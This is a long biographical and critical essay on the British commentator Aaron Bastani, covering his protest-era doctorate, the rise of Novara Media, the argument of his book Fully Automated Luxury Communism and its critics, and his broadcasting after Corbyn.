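# Aaron Bastani: co-founder of Novara Media and author of Fully Automated Luxury Communism

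## Student protest, a doctorate and the rise of Novara Media, 2010 to 2019

Aaron Bastani, born in 1984, is a British socialist political commentator, broadcaster and author. In 2011 he and the writer James Butler started Novara Media, a left-wing media organisation that began as a radio show and is funded by donations. It now has a larger digital presence than any similar British left-wing platform, according to *Novara Media and the Rise of the Digital Left*, a 2025 journal article. Bastani regularly presents its long-form interview show, Downstream. Many people who have never watched it know him for the phrase "fully automated luxury communism", his name for a society in which machines do most of the work and everyone owns the output in common. He used the phrase as the title of his 2019 book.

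Bastani grew up as Aaron Peters and published under that name until 2014, when he took his father's surname. After a bachelor's and a master's degree at University College London (UCL), he moved to Royal Holloway, University of London, for a doctorate on digital activism. His supervisor, Andrew Chadwick, lists the thesis in *PhD Students* as "Strike! Occupy! Retweet!: The Relationship Between Collective and Connective Action in Austerity Britain", with the doctorate awarded in 2015. Bastani was helping to run the protests he studied, and both much of what he argued in these years and the main criticism of the thesis stem from that dual role.

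### The protests of 2010

In the autumn of 2010 Britain's coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats proposed to let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year, nearly three times the existing limit. It also planned to cut the Education Maintenance Allowance, a weekly payment to teenagers from poorer families who stayed in education. Students marched in London and occupied buildings on campuses across the country. Peters (2010) wrote *The student movement 2010: The rise of the dissent entrepreneur* for the political blog Left Foot Forward from inside the occupation at UCL. He said he would stay for as long as the university allowed, and he thought even this one part of the movement was showing in practice what protest on the social web could do.

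He developed the idea with Guy Aitchison, a friend and fellow occupier, in *The Open-Sourcing of Political Activism*. They wrote the essay at the end of 2010 for *Fight Back!*, a collection on the winter's protests, and the website openDemocracy republished it the following spring. The essay describes how the student movement's official leadership lost control of it. The National Union of Students (NUS) helped to bring 50,000 people to the first big march on 10 November. When some of them occupied the Conservative Party's headquarters at Millbank, the union's president, Aaron Porter, denounced them and refused to back further direct action. Looser groups and the campus occupations took over. On the day the government won the parliamentary vote on the fees, 200 people stood with glowsticks at the NUS vigil on the Embankment while 30,000 marched to Parliament Square, by the essay's count.

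Aitchison and Peters borrowed a contrast from the programmer Eric Raymond to explain why the looser groups had done better. In Raymond's "cathedral" model, a closed team writes the software and the public sees only the finished releases. In his "bazaar" model, the code is developed in public, so many more people can find and fix faults. Aitchison and Peters saw trade unions, the NUS and the Stop the War Coalition, which had organised the marches against the invasion of Iraq, as cathedrals because a central office set the strategy and the members turned up. They saw the new protests as bazaars, which drew their ideas, skills and contacts from whoever joined in. If people could now organise at scale without organisations, they suggested, political parties and perhaps national legislatures might become obsolete.

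They qualified this, writing that no single model would be enough against the cuts and that activists would have to slowly persuade trade unions to act. They also suggested that anyone hoping to shift the Labour Party might learn from the Tea Party, the American conservative movement that was then pulling the Republican Party to the right from outside its hierarchy. That suggestion has held up better than their forecast about parties, since within five years Peters, by then known as Bastani, was putting much of his energy into supporting a party leader.

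### Collective and connective action

The thesis takes up the same question, starting from the problem of collective action, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in the 1960s. If a campaign stops a rise in fees, every student benefits, including those who stayed at home, so each has a reason to let the others march. Olson concluded that large groups seldom act together unless an organisation rewards or pressures their members. In 2012 the political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg proposed that digital networks allow another kind of co-operation, which they called connective action. Individuals share personal content with people they know or follow, and this sharing does much of the co-ordinating that formal organisations used to do.

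UK Uncut, a campaign against tax avoidance, is the clearest example from Bastani's own material. In autumn 2010 a loosely connected group used Twitter, Facebook, email and smartphones to gather people at Vodafone's flagship shop in London and block its entrance, in protest at an alleged £6 billion of avoided tax. Newspapers and Twitter users spread the story. Strangers elsewhere with the same grievance used the same tools to copy the protest at their own high-street branches, without having to join anything first, and coverage of those protests brought in more people. Aitchison and Peters counted over fifty self-organised actions on 18 December alone, from Aberdeen to Truro.

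Malcolm Gladwell had made a well-known objection to all this in the New Yorker, arguing that people take real risks only alongside those they already know and trust, and that online ties are too weak to support such risks. Aitchison and Peters answered that strangers were meeting through UK Uncut, taking risks together and becoming friends. This is a fair reply to the strong form of Gladwell's claim, though their evidence was a couple of months old and they were enthusiasts. It also left open how long such ties would last. Research published in 2015 by Cristina Flesher Fominaya and by Anastasia Kavada found that some familiar tensions of collective action persisted in networked movements.

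The most detailed public account of the thesis is *Some Due Diligence on Aaron Bastani*, a hostile post on Jeremy Duns's personal blog. It describes two case studies, the student movement (including the UCL occupation) and UK Uncut. Bastani gathered his material by participant observation, joining in the events he studied and recording them, and by interviewing activists, some of them friends. He found that neither movement had leaders in the ordinary sense, but each had a core of influential "networked individuals", and ideas and people moved between the two. He also gave weight to a few political websites. Their readerships were small but included editors and producers, so the sites carried news of the occupation into the mainstream press.

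The thesis is more cautious than the 2010 essay, in which Aitchison and Peters presented the "iron law of oligarchy" as an argument made by the defenders of hierarchy. The law is the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that every organisation ends up ruled by a few. The networked individuals in the thesis are a few people with far more influence than the rest, though they are not officials and nobody elected them or could dismiss them.

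Duns complains that Bastani was one of those few and did not say so. In the thesis, Bastani presents himself as an observer first and a participant second. Yet Duns points to a video of Bastani leading a UK Uncut demonstration outside a Topshop store in November 2010, and to an interview with the Mail that year in which he said "I am almost my own case study". In 2011 the journalist Laurie Penny wrote in the New Statesman that Peters and another activist, Ben Beach, were "the sort of leader that this staunchly leaderless movement would otherwise have". Duns says the thesis omits all of this, along with Bastani's own articles on the protests, and considers the omissions academic misconduct.

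Bastani rejected the charge in emails of December 2018, which Duns published. He wrote that researchers using participant observation do not claim to be impartial, and that he had checked the method's limits against interview data and declared his political commitments in the text. He said the study was exploratory, meant to produce hypotheses for others to test, and that three academics had passed it without corrections. He did not see why a doctoral thesis had to cite its author's old blog posts. Chadwick still lists the doctorate as awarded. Bastani's defence of the method is reasonable, but it doesn't quite answer the point about disclosure. That point affects how far one can rely on his finding that a small core of activists mattered a great deal, because he was a member of that core.

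In a Medium post in April 2016, Bastani said he had written the 100,000 words of his thesis in six months, which he partly credited to a high-carbohydrate diet and a new MacBook Pro. During the doctorate he sold tomatoes at weekends while working on Novara.

### From Resonance FM to Novara Media

Penny had introduced Bastani to James Butler, an Oxford English graduate, during the fees protests. In June 2011 the two began an hour-long weekly programme on Resonance FM, a London community radio station. They called it Novara, after the Italian city in Elio Petri's film *The Working Class Goes to Heaven* (1971), and thought of it as a kind of socialist night school for the movement that remained after the protests. Early episodes covered the future of higher education and new ways of organising in a recession. One was about what activists in 2011 could learn from Italy in the 1970s, particularly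 from Autonomia, a movement that had organised outside the established parties and unions.

That Italian influence shows in how the founders described themselves. *Novara* (2013), a self-description published on the radical website libcom in June 2013, introduced the show as "an autonomous media assemblage" that would combine audio, video and text and ignore the timetable of a mainstream press "which confuses a deadline for a truth". Other people from the direct-action wing of the student movement joined that year, and the radio show became Novara Media. An interest in how journalism works was already evident in January 2013, when Bastani, still using the name Peters, chaired a discussion between Butler and Penny about British commentators. The summary in *Audio* (Penny, 2013) describes the British media as exceptional in being part of the political class, and suggests that this position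 was under threat as the old models of journalistic authority broke down.

Much of Novara's early output was short, and Bastani compared it to BuzzFeed. His own series, IMO Bastani ("in my opinion"), consisted of brief videos to camera, one of which launched the luxury communism slogan in 2014. He later had a podcast, The Bastani Factor, and presented two programmes with Michael Walker, The Fix and TyskySour. In one episode of TyskySour, the hosts and their colleague Ash Sarkar discussed whether Bashar al-Assad had used chemical weapons in Syria and what the response should be. In another, the guest was Tom Mills, who discussed the crisis in the British media.

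openDemocracy's *Aaron Bastani*, a contributor biography from the last stage of his doctorate, says he had also written for the Guardian, Vice and the London Review of Books, and had co-founded a second venture, Silke Digital. A later biography, Verso's *Aaron Bastani*, lists his research interests as new media, social movements, asymmetric strategies and "post-scarcity political economy", the economics of goods so cheap to produce that nobody needs to ration them by price. Post-scarcity political economy became the subject of his book. In December 2018 he told Duns that he still meant to turn his thesis into a book as well.

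### An ally of Corbyn's Labour

At first, Novara's contributors ranged from sceptical of the Labour Party to hostile towards it, understandably, since their politics came from occupations and street protest. But Penny had described Bastani in a 2011 article as a former member of David Miliband's campaign team for the Labour leadership.

Jeremy Corbyn's candidacy for the Labour leadership in 2015 changed the outlet's view. Corbyn was a veteran left-wing MP, and people at Novara regarded him and his allies John McDonnell and Diane Abbott as friends of the movements outside Parliament. They interviewed him in July 2015, on the day he became the bookmakers' favourite, and 60,000 people watched the interview within the week. He won and led the party until 2020. The politics of the movement around him became known as Corbynism, and Novara became one of its best-known outlets.

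*A Party for Autonomy* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Royal Holloway, examines why activists who distrusted political parties committed themselves to one. It follows people from the autonomist wing of the 2010 student movement into the movement for Corbyn and considers two standard explanations. The first is that both movements were continuations of a single formative moment. The second is that the activists had kept their networks, ideas and resources alive through a lean period until a new opportunity came. The thesis finds neither sufficient and instead describes an assemblage, a shifting combination of people and practices. Novara still fits the second explanation fairly well, because it kept a set of student activists talking to one another in public for the four years between the protests and Corbyn's campaign. In *Fight the power*, an account of research at the London School of Economics,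 Dr Cammaerts traces Corbyn's rise to the anger of the wider anti-austerity protests and argues that the same anger fed the campaign to leave the European Union. Novara was divided before the 2016 referendum, with Bastani at first arguing for leaving and Butler for remaining.

Novara's audience grew quickly. At the May 2015 general election, its live blog had 5,500 readers and its most popular election article had 3,700. At the June 2017 election, its website received a quarter of a million hits, its Facebook videos had 2.3 million views, and it reached 1.2 million people through Facebook on polling day. Bastani put its total Facebook reach during that campaign at three million. These figures are all Novara's own, and "reach" is a loose measure because it counts anyone whose screen showed a post. The core audience was much smaller. Duns quotes a 2017 Guardian report that Novara had 700 supporters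 and 10,000 committed viewers and listeners. About 15 volunteers ran the organisation at the time, with some 200 paid contributors.

Labour lost the 2017 election but did far better than the polls had suggested, and the Conservatives lost their majority. Journalists looking for an explanation took notice of Novara, The Canary, Skwawkbox and a few other pro-Corbyn sites. The BBC presenter Nick Robinson accused such outlets of a "guerrilla war" on the mainstream media. The people at Novara thought the established press had a narrow view of politics and had missed a change in the national mood. Bastani and Butler had already discussed the press, the election and the relationship between media, truth and politics in an episode listed beside Novara Media's *Election Countdown*. Bastani was by now a regular guest on the BBC, Sky News and Channel 4, often as a stand-in for Labour's front bench.

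As Bastani's audience grew, he came under closer scrutiny, and people kept bringing up two episodes from this period. In 2017 he tweeted that Labour's membership had risen by 150,000, a false claim that many people repeated. Sam Bright of the BBC suggested that it may have begun as a typing error by the Labour MP Richard Burgon, but Burgon's tweet came shortly after Bastani's, so the origin is unclear. Bastani had shared a wrong number with a large following that was inclined to believe it, which was awkward because he accused the mainstream press of misleading people.

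The second dispute was angrier. Every November the Royal British Legion, a charity for military veterans, sells paper poppies that people wear in memory of the war dead. On The Bastani Factor in November 2018, Bastani called the appeal "grotesque" and said it had a "racist" and "white supremacist" feel. The reason he gave, that it had "a kind of triumphalist militarism to it", does little to support the words about race. The Sun attacked him, as did Tom Watson, Labour's deputy leader, and Nia Griffith, the shadow defence secretary, who suggested that the party should expel him. Unease about militarism in public remembrance is fairly common on the British left, and the row would probably have been smaller if he had limited his criticism to that.

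Labour's heavy defeat in the December 2019 election changed how people judged the sites that had supported Corbyn. After 2017 a common view, first put forward by Chadwick, held that digital media and younger activists were renewing Labour "from the outside in". According to an article published by LSE (2020), Labour's own review of the 2019 campaign gave the alternative media only a short passage on page 96, and commentators had begun to tell a story of decline. Sarkar had interviewed Corbyn on Novara in October 2019, just two months before the election.

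## The argument of Fully Automated Luxury Communism and its critics, 2014 to 2019

Bastani's book came out six months before that election, under a title he had been using since 2014. In a Novara video that year, he argued for public ownership of automated machinery so that it would raise living standards, which were then falling. In November, the blogger markwrightuk88 (2014) reported in *Fully automated luxury communism* first hearing the phrase from Novara, and imagined a 15-hour working week with no cut in pay. The Guardian interviewed Bastani for an article about the phrase in March 2015, and Connolly, in *Political pragmatism and utopian anticipation*, dates its wider recognition to that article. Bastani also made his case in a Vice article headlined "Britain Doesn't Need More Austerity, It Needs Luxury Communism". The Institute of Network Cultures still called the idea "a vague concept"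 in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2016).

Accounts differ on who coined the phrase "fully automated luxury communism". Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, and Robinson (2019), in *Bruce Robinson reviews Aaron Bastani's 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, both credit Bastani. The Anarchist Communist Group's *What is Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2020) instead credits people around Plan C, a British anti-capitalist group. Some of its members saw the slogan "Luxury for All" on a demonstration in Berlin and adopted it as a joke, and a Tumblr blog called Luxury Communism helped spread the idea. Mueller (2019), in *The Palace of the Future Is Nearly Complete*, traces "luxury communism" to Marxists on Tumblr and says Bastani made videos for a "fully automated" version. e-flux's *Is a Post-Work, Post-Scarcity Future Possible* dates the half-serious meme to around the time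 of the Occupy protests, which began in 2011. Most likely the shorter phrase was already a joke on the London left, and Bastani either lengthened it or made the longer version famous.

Verso published the book on 11 June 2019. The same day, the New York Times ran Bastani's essay "The World Is a Mess. We Need Fully Automated Luxury Communism", which the Acton Institute's hostile reply, *The folly of 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'* (2019), described as a lengthy excerpt. Bastani describes "an age of crisis", with low growth, low productivity, low wages and climate breakdown, in a passage that Grunberg reproduces in *Automated*. In another passage, which Futurism quotes, he says a new society is already visible in outline, as different from the present one as the twentieth century was from feudalism. According to the line under the headline, asteroid mining, gene editing and synthetic meat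 would be used to meet everyone's needs "in style".

### From cheap information to common ownership

Bastani divides human history by three great changes in technology. About 12,000 years ago people began to farm, which gave them a surplus and let them settle. From the middle of the eighteenth century, steam engines and fossil fuels made industrial capitalism possible. The Third Disruption, his name for the present shift, began with the transistor. It makes information very cheap, and he expects much else to become very cheap too.

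Bastani argues that fully automated luxury communism will arrive when capitalism faces five crises it can't solve. Featherstone, in *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, lists them as climate change, scarce resources, an ageing population, growing poverty and automation. Bastani expects them to end capitalism over about twenty years, and he sees the financial crash of 2008 as the start of its decline. He regards unemployment caused by machines as the most decisive of the five, according to Mariqueo-Russell and Read (2019), in *Fully automated luxury barbarism*.

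The book's central economic argument is about marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit of a good. Recording a song may take thousands of pounds, but another digital copy costs almost nothing. Competing sellers tend to undercut one another until the price is close to marginal cost, which for a digital file is close to zero, so nobody recovers the cost of the recording. Firms therefore use copyright, patents and subscriptions to restrict copying. Bastani regards this as rationing for the sake of profit. He draws on the economist Paul Romer, who saw technical progress as a rearrangement of information that anyone could then copy at almost no cost. Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence*, points out that Bastani, unlike Romer, holds that capitalism will prevent most people from enjoying the gains.

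Bastani then extends this reasoning from songs to nearly everything. He argues that if information makes up a growing share of what goes into food, medicine or energy, their costs should fall as the cost of music did. Dale gives the name "Bastani's Law" to the book's claim that "information, resources, energy, health, labour and food want to be free". The end point is post-scarcity, where goods are too cheap to need rationing. Exeposé (2019), a student newspaper in Exeter, compared this abundance to copying and pasting.

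He is confident that all this will happen quickly because improvements in technology compound. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Doubling at that pace multiplies a quantity by 32 in ten years, about 1,000 in twenty and about a million in forty. If the cost of a calculation halved on the same schedule, one that cost £1,000 would cost about a tenth of a penny after forty years.

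Physical goods tend to follow a gentler rule, the experience curve, which Bastani also uses. Their cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. At 20 per cent, a rate often quoted for solar panels, ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11 per cent of its starting level. But ten doublings mean making about a thousand times as many panels as the world had made before, and an industry can't keep repeating that growth once it matures.

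Bastani's argument is strongest on energy. In *Red Player One*, an interview about the book in The Quietus, he said the Earth receives enough solar power in ninety minutes to meet present needs for a year. He is roughly right. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 173,000 trillion watts, or about 930 exajoules in ninety minutes (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and the world used about 600 exajoules in 2019. Only a little over half the light reaches the ground, so a year's energy takes about an hour and three-quarters to arrive. To supply the world's energy, panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover about half a million square kilometres, the area of Spain. The difficulty is in building the panels and storing the power.

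Bastani acknowledges that lithium and cobalt, which batteries need, are limited. He argues that without another source of minerals, the Earth's limits would keep any society after capitalism in scarcity, so he proposes mining asteroids. His favourite is 16 Psyche, a metallic asteroid between Mars and Jupiter whose iron he values at $10 quintillion, over 100,000 times what the world economy produced in 2019. That valuation depends on today's prices, but by his own reasoning about abundance, the price of iron would collapse long before anyone sold that much of it.

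The other technologies are automation, gene editing and food without animals. He expects robots and artificial intelligence to take over most labour. Growing meat from cells would save land and work, though he warns that it might use more energy than present farming. He was careless about medicine, telling The Quietus that Huntington's disease, sickle-cell anaemia and Parkinson's all result from a single faulty letter of DNA, and that with the right funding and patent rules they could be gone in ten years. Sickle-cell anaemia does result from a single faulty letter, but Huntington's comes from a repeated stretch of DNA, and most cases of Parkinson's have no single genetic cause.

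In Bastani's account, this amounts to communism only if ownership changes. If private firms own the robots and patents, he expects them to lay people off and restrict supply. He wants common ownership so that everyone gets the cheap goods and free time.

Bastani found this conclusion in the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, Karl Marx's notebooks from 1857 and 1858. Marx imagined machinery embodying so much accumulated knowledge that workers mainly watched over it. Output would depend more on science than on hours worked. Capitalism would still measure wealth in hours of labour, while competition drove every firm to use fewer of them. Marx thought this contradiction would eventually break the system and leave people with time of their own. Bastani takes from Marx the idea that machines can replace labour altogether and the hope that they will free people from toil. Mueller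 notes that the passage was also a favourite of thinkers from the Italian movements that had inspired Novara.

### The programme

Bastani wants left-wing governments to win ordinary elections and begin the transition at once. Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* quotes fairly detailed proposals for these governments from the book. Public bodies would stop outsourcing and provide services directly. Councils, hospitals and universities would spend as much as possible locally, as Preston in northern England had begun to do, under a policy he calls "municipal protectionism". A firm might have to be a worker-owned co-operative, or be based within ten kilometres, to bid for some contracts. Publicly owned regional banks would lend to such firms and to clean-energy projects. Central banks would give less priority to low inflation and more to wages, productivity and affordable housing. He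 also wants to transfer technology to poorer countries and replace GDP with an "abundance index".

The programme centres on Universal Basic Services (UBS), the free provision to everyone of services such as housing, transport, education and healthcare. HowTheLightGetsIn's *We have a world to win* wrongly says Bastani champions Universal Basic Income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Isocracy Network's *Universal Basic Services and a Federal Job Guarantee (UBS-FJG)* puts UBS at the core, and the Quillette review says he considers UBI briefly and rejects it, partly because Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek had favoured versions of it. Dale names full automation and UBS as Bastani's central slogans, and remarks on how closely they resemble those of Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whose *Inventing the Future* (2015) called for full automation and UBI.

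Bastani later gave better reasons for opposing UBI than who else supports it. Bastani (2023), in *The left should champion universal basic services, not UBI*, discussed a pilot in which 30 people would receive £1,600 a month. Paying that to 38 million working-age people would cost £730 billion a year, though he accepted that nobody was proposing it. He then considered a more modest scheme that the pressure group Compass had modelled in 2016, which would have paid £244 a month to working-age adults and smaller sums to others. It would have added more than £170 billion a year to public spending and cut child poverty only from 16 to 10 per cent. For the same money, he argued, Britain could have free higher education, a national care service, free public transport, public broadband and abundant social housing. He did not cost each of these, so the comparison is less exact than it looks. His political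 point is stronger, since British voters already know and like public services.

The Quillette reviewer, a free-market economist, objects that universal basic services take away the choice that cash gives people. Bastani's 2023 article partly answers this by arguing that cutting carbon emissions takes planning, and that a government can plan a railway or a housing programme but not millions of separate purchases.

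In 2019 the argument of *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* looked like a possible agenda for government. The Financial Times, quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, called it a snapshot of the "radical narrative" that would frame a Corbyn government's programme. Mueller was less impressed and called the book's communism "cybernetic Corbynism".

### Objections and replies

Even if the technology arrives, its owners will have good reason to restrict access to it, and they can already do so with patents and copyrights. Featherstone asks why they would give up that control, and finds no theory of power or class struggle in the book that could explain it. Late in the book, Bastani says the outcome depends on political will. He repeated this in Huck's *Could fully automated luxury communism ever work*, saying the future he wanted was "not inevitable" and "has to be politically contested".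 Featherstone thinks this conflicts with the rest of the book's argument, in which technology drives history and the limits on copying eventually fail by themselves.

The Quietus asked what would stop investors from moving their money out of any country that tried this. Bastani agreed that capital flight was probably the main obstacle, and said the left had feared it since François Mitterrand's government in France ran into it in 1983. He suggested a tax on financial transactions. He also thought people exaggerated the danger, because much British wealth is in buildings, and factories, universities and skilled engineers are hard to move. He said London's rich would put up with a few more points of income tax, and that their real fear is a threat to private property. This is a sensible answer about tax rises but a poor defence of his own programme, which threatens private property because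 it ends in common ownership.

Environmental critics had the most to say, although Bastani treats climate change as an emergency and wants the world off fossil fuels by 2040. Dale argues that new solar power may add to fossil energy without replacing it, and that coal-powered Chinese factories make many of the panels. Mariqueo-Russell and Read add that physics limits the efficiency of panels and wind turbines. They are right that efficiency can't keep doubling like the transistor count on a chip, but Bastani's argument depends mainly on panels getting cheaper, and better manufacturing has caused much of the fall in their price. They are wrong that solar technology depends on rare earths, since ordinary panels use silicon.

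Mariqueo-Russell and Read are more persuasive about Britain. Bastani cites a fall in the country's energy use of 2 per cent a year since about 2000 as evidence that living standards can rise while consumption falls. They reply that once imported goods are included, Britain's carbon footprint fell by only 0.5 to 1 per cent a year. Their figure measures carbon rather than energy, but Dale makes the same objection about energy use, which fell partly because factories moved abroad.

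Ville Kellokumpu's review in Society and Space, *From scarcity to abundance and beyond*, focuses on asteroid mining. Reaching the asteroids would use scarce energy and materials on Earth during the decades when emissions have to fall. This seems to me the weakest part of the book, because metal from space could hardly arrive in time to build an energy system due by 2040. The business evidence was poor too. Mueller points out that Planetary Resources, one of the mining ventures that made Bastani optimistic, had run short of money and been bought by a blockchain company.

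Bastani's general reply is that the Earth has limits but technology keeps moving them. He told The Quietus about London in the 1890s, when the city depended on tens of thousands of horses and people feared that their manure would limit its growth. The car removed that problem, which shows that a forecast of limits can fail, but it also became a large source of the emissions he wants to eliminate. Jason Barker argued more broadly in the Los Angeles Review of Books that past technological transitions have consistently brought ecological destruction.

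Annie Lowrey's review for the Atlantic, *Give Us Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, is friendlier. She found the vision compelling and useful but thought Bastani had recent economic history the wrong way round, because he gave capitalism no credit for reducing poverty. He writes that the system "on nearly every measure, is going backwards". That was a defensible description of British wages after 2008, but it was wrong about the world as a whole, where the share of people in extreme poverty had fallen steeply since 1990, above all in Asia.

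The Quillette reviewer disputes the theory as well as the history, pointing out that supermarkets make money on volume by selling hundreds of once-expensive products for very little, and that Google and Facebook became rich by giving their services away. When abundance destroys a business, as online booking did to many travel agents, others replace it. These examples refute the claim that capitalism can't survive very cheap goods. They are a weaker answer to Bastani's complaint about rationing, because Google and Facebook still profit from controlling something scarce, their users' attention.

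The same reviewer challenges Bastani on the record of socialist states. Bastani says communism was impossible before the Third Disruption, so the Soviet Union never had it. The reviewer answers that he still proposes a long transition through socialism, which had failed in all of more than two dozen attempts. In The Quietus, Bastani defended the word "communism" by saying that Marx had used it for what comes after scarcity, and that one can write about the Catholic Church despite the Inquisition. The interviewer replied that he wasn't proposing to run society on Catholicism. Bastani also said the left must confront the crimes of the last century, but the Quillette reviewer found almost nothing about them in the book. Still, co-operatives, local purchasing and free buses are far from Soviet planning, and Kellokumpu complains that the programme amounts to social democracy.

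Benanav questions whether automation explains the weak demand for labour. He describes an "automation discourse" which holds that machines are already displacing workers, that a nearly workless society is close, and that only a guaranteed income can prevent disaster. Bastani shares the first two beliefs but prefers services to the income. Benanav replied that robots still struggled with doors and laundry, examples that are now dated. His fuller argument, in the book of the same name that Horgan (2021) reviewed for Radical Philosophy, doesn't depend on them. He blames slow economic growth, and notes that output per worker would have been rising fast if machines had been replacing people quickly, but it had not been. Bastani's New York Times essay also lists low productivity among the signs of crisis.

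Mueller accepts that automation changes work but thinks it mostly splits work into well-paid jobs designing systems and badly paid jobs serving them, such as that of a Kenyan mother who labels images to train driverless cars. He adds that employers have often chosen machines to weaken organised workers. Marx said in *Capital* that one could write a history of inventions made for that purpose. On this view, a government that took over the factories would also take over machines designed to control the people in them, and Bastani has little to say about how workers would redesign those machines.

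In a piece also titled *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, Graham-Leigh asks whether readers would like such a society if they got it. Mariqueo-Russell and Read object that Bastani treats luxury as wellbeing, although extra wealth does little for happiness beyond a certain level. The book does promise lives like those of today's billionaires. Bastani was more modest when The Quietus asked him about boredom and the loss of purpose. He wanted a shorter working week and a revival of civic life, with free football pitches and local swimming pools, none of which requires asteroid mining. That is closer to the version Fisher and Thorne had imagined in *Luxury communism*, with frescoed ceilings in the public baths.

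## Broadcasting and commentary after Corbyn, 2020 to 2026

On the eve of the December 2019 election, Bastani predicted that Labour would win more than 36 per cent of the vote, according to The JC (the Jewish Chronicle, 2021). Labour won 32 per cent and 202 seats, its fewest since 1935. The final polls had put the party at about 33 or 34 per cent, so his prediction was high but plausible. Pollsters had underestimated Labour by several points in 2017, and he may have expected them to do so again.

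### Leaving Labour

Keir Starmer succeeded Corbyn in April 2020. Within days, someone leaked a long internal report on how Labour had handled complaints of antisemitism. It quoted private messages in which senior staff insulted colleagues on the left of the party. Novara told viewers of its evening show that officials had sabotaged Labour's election chances. Bastani wrote for Novara about one of these officials, who he said had been a contender to become general secretary under Starmer. Martin Forde, the barrister Labour appointed to investigate, concluded in 2022 that headquarters staff had been wrong to pursue a separate election strategy in secret, but that this was highly unlikely to have cost Labour victory in 2017. Novara has continued to report on the party's internal workings. Childs (2026), in *Labour Rehires Senior Rightwinger Whose Unit Bungled Antisemitism Complaints*, reported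 that a former head of the complaints unit had returned to the job.

At first Bastani wanted the left to stay in Labour. Novara published an appeal by the MPs Ian Lavery and Jon Trickett against quitting, and before the 2020 elections to Labour's National Executive Committee, its governing body, Bastani urged people who had left to rejoin and vote. On 29 October 2020 the Equality and Human Rights Commission published its report on antisemitism in the party, and Labour suspended Corbyn over his response. Bastani wrote that the damage Starmer was doing to himself "extinguishes much chance of a Labour government", because the Conservatives could go into the next election calling Labour the real racists.

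That forecast was wrong. Labour won 411 seats in 2024, but with about 34 per cent of the vote, well below the 40 per cent it had won under Corbyn in 2017, so both sides of the old argument could cite the result in support.

On 5 February 2021 The JC reported that Bastani had left Labour. Its sources in the party alleged that he had quit his local party in Hampshire after learning of an investigation into his conduct. Labour's press office would not comment. Bastani told the paper that he did not discuss personal affiliations and that staff who passed on membership data were being unprofessional. He added that if Labour would suspend a journalist "at the drop of a hat", it would struggle to build the kind of coalition that had elected Joe Biden.

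On Twitter he called claims that Labour had suspended him "complete nonsense". He shared an email to his local party secretary, which he said he had sent after ending his membership "a while back", and described the exchange as cordial. The JC had alleged an investigation, not a suspension, so his denial did not directly address its claim. He did not publicly give the paper a political reason for leaving, although his criticism of Starmer over the previous months suggests a plausible one.

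The JC's article did not specify the allegations, but it listed some of his past posts about Labour and antisemitism. In one, he called Chris Williamson "legendary". The Board of Deputies of British Jews had accused Williamson, a former Labour MP, of "Jew baiting". After 68 rabbis signed a letter condemning antisemitism in the party, Bastani suggested in another post that Corbyn's office should have looked into most of the signatories' records, though those records had no bearing on whether the rabbis were right about Labour.

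### Novara without Corbyn

Novara rose with Corbyn, but roughly 95% of its YouTube subscribers have joined since his leadership ended. The channel had 65,000 subscribers in March 2020, just before he stood down. It had 170,000 by October 2021, about 666,000 by the end of 2023 and 1.23 million in 2026. Total views have grown even faster, from about 10 million before the pandemic to more than 460 million.

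Subscribing to a YouTube channel is free, so the number of donors is a better guide to whether the organisation can last. Novara reached 10,000 monthly donors in July 2022, after a fundraising drive that May, and had nearly 15,000 in January 2024, about one for every 44 subscribers. Novara has no paywall, and in August 2026 it was asking on its website for as little as £1 a month.

In the terms of Bastani's book, a video has a marginal cost close to zero, though a commercial publisher might charge for access to recover the expense of making it. Novara lets everyone watch and relies on a small minority to pay, which raises the free-rider problem described by Mancur Olson and discussed in Bastani's doctoral thesis. Enough people have contributed to keep Novara going, but they are paying for a staff of a few dozen at most, a far smaller task than running an economy on the same principle.

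Novara was once run by volunteers, but by 2024 it had 25 paid staff, all earning the same hourly rate. That rate rose from £18 in 2022 to £19 in 2024 and £20.50 in 2026, or about £40,000 a year for a 37.5-hour week. Declan McDowell-Naylor, a Cardiff University researcher who had interviewed people at several left-wing outlets, said in 2021 that Novara had the best chance of lasting. He also found its staff preoccupied with the tension between becoming more professional and remaining a political project.

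Some of Novara's work was conventional journalism. In January 2024 it revealed that managers at the train company Avanti West Coast had seen an internal presentation describing government subsidies as "free money". A Labour MP raised the story in the House of Commons, and Avanti apologised. Later that year Novara withdrew a video about the Labour donor Gary Lubner, accepted that the video's claims were defamatory, and gave money to two charities in his name.

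Novara's dependence on YouTube had become obvious on 26 October 2021, when YouTube deleted its whole channel without warning. YouTube first said that Novara had broken its rules but did not say which ones. It soon restored the channel, which a member of the public had wrongly reported as spam, and apologised for making the "wrong call". The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch and the head of the press regulator Impress both criticised YouTube. Brendan O'Neill and James Bloodworth, two columnists unsympathetic to Novara, pointed out that its head of video, Gary McQuiggin, had in 2020 defended Twitter's right as a private company to remove accounts. Someone can accept that right and still object when a company uses it by mistake and gives no reason. But the episode did show how much a publisher risks by building its audience on someone else's platform, and the socialist case for owning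 such platforms in common would have applied just as well to the accounts McQuiggin was happy to see removed.

Bastani has contributed to the growth most visibly through his regular appearances on Novara Live, the weekday news programme formerly called TyskySour. Michael Walker became its main presenter. Bastani joined Walker and the American journalist Mehdi Hasan, for example, to discuss why Donald Trump had won the 2024 presidential election. In May 2023 the New Statesman placed Bastani 50th on its list of the most influential people on the British left, for his role at Novara.

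### Downstream

Bastani and Ash Sarkar are the best-known presenters of Downstream, where an episode is usually a single conversation of an hour or more, released as a video and a podcast. On the television panels where he made his name, Bastani had a couple of minutes to get the better of an opponent. Andy Beckett of the Guardian, reviewing his book in 2019, called him "an effective but slippery broadcaster", always fluent and able to change register quickly. Long interviews require different skills, because the guest has time to build an argument and the audience usually has only the presenter to identify its weaknesses.

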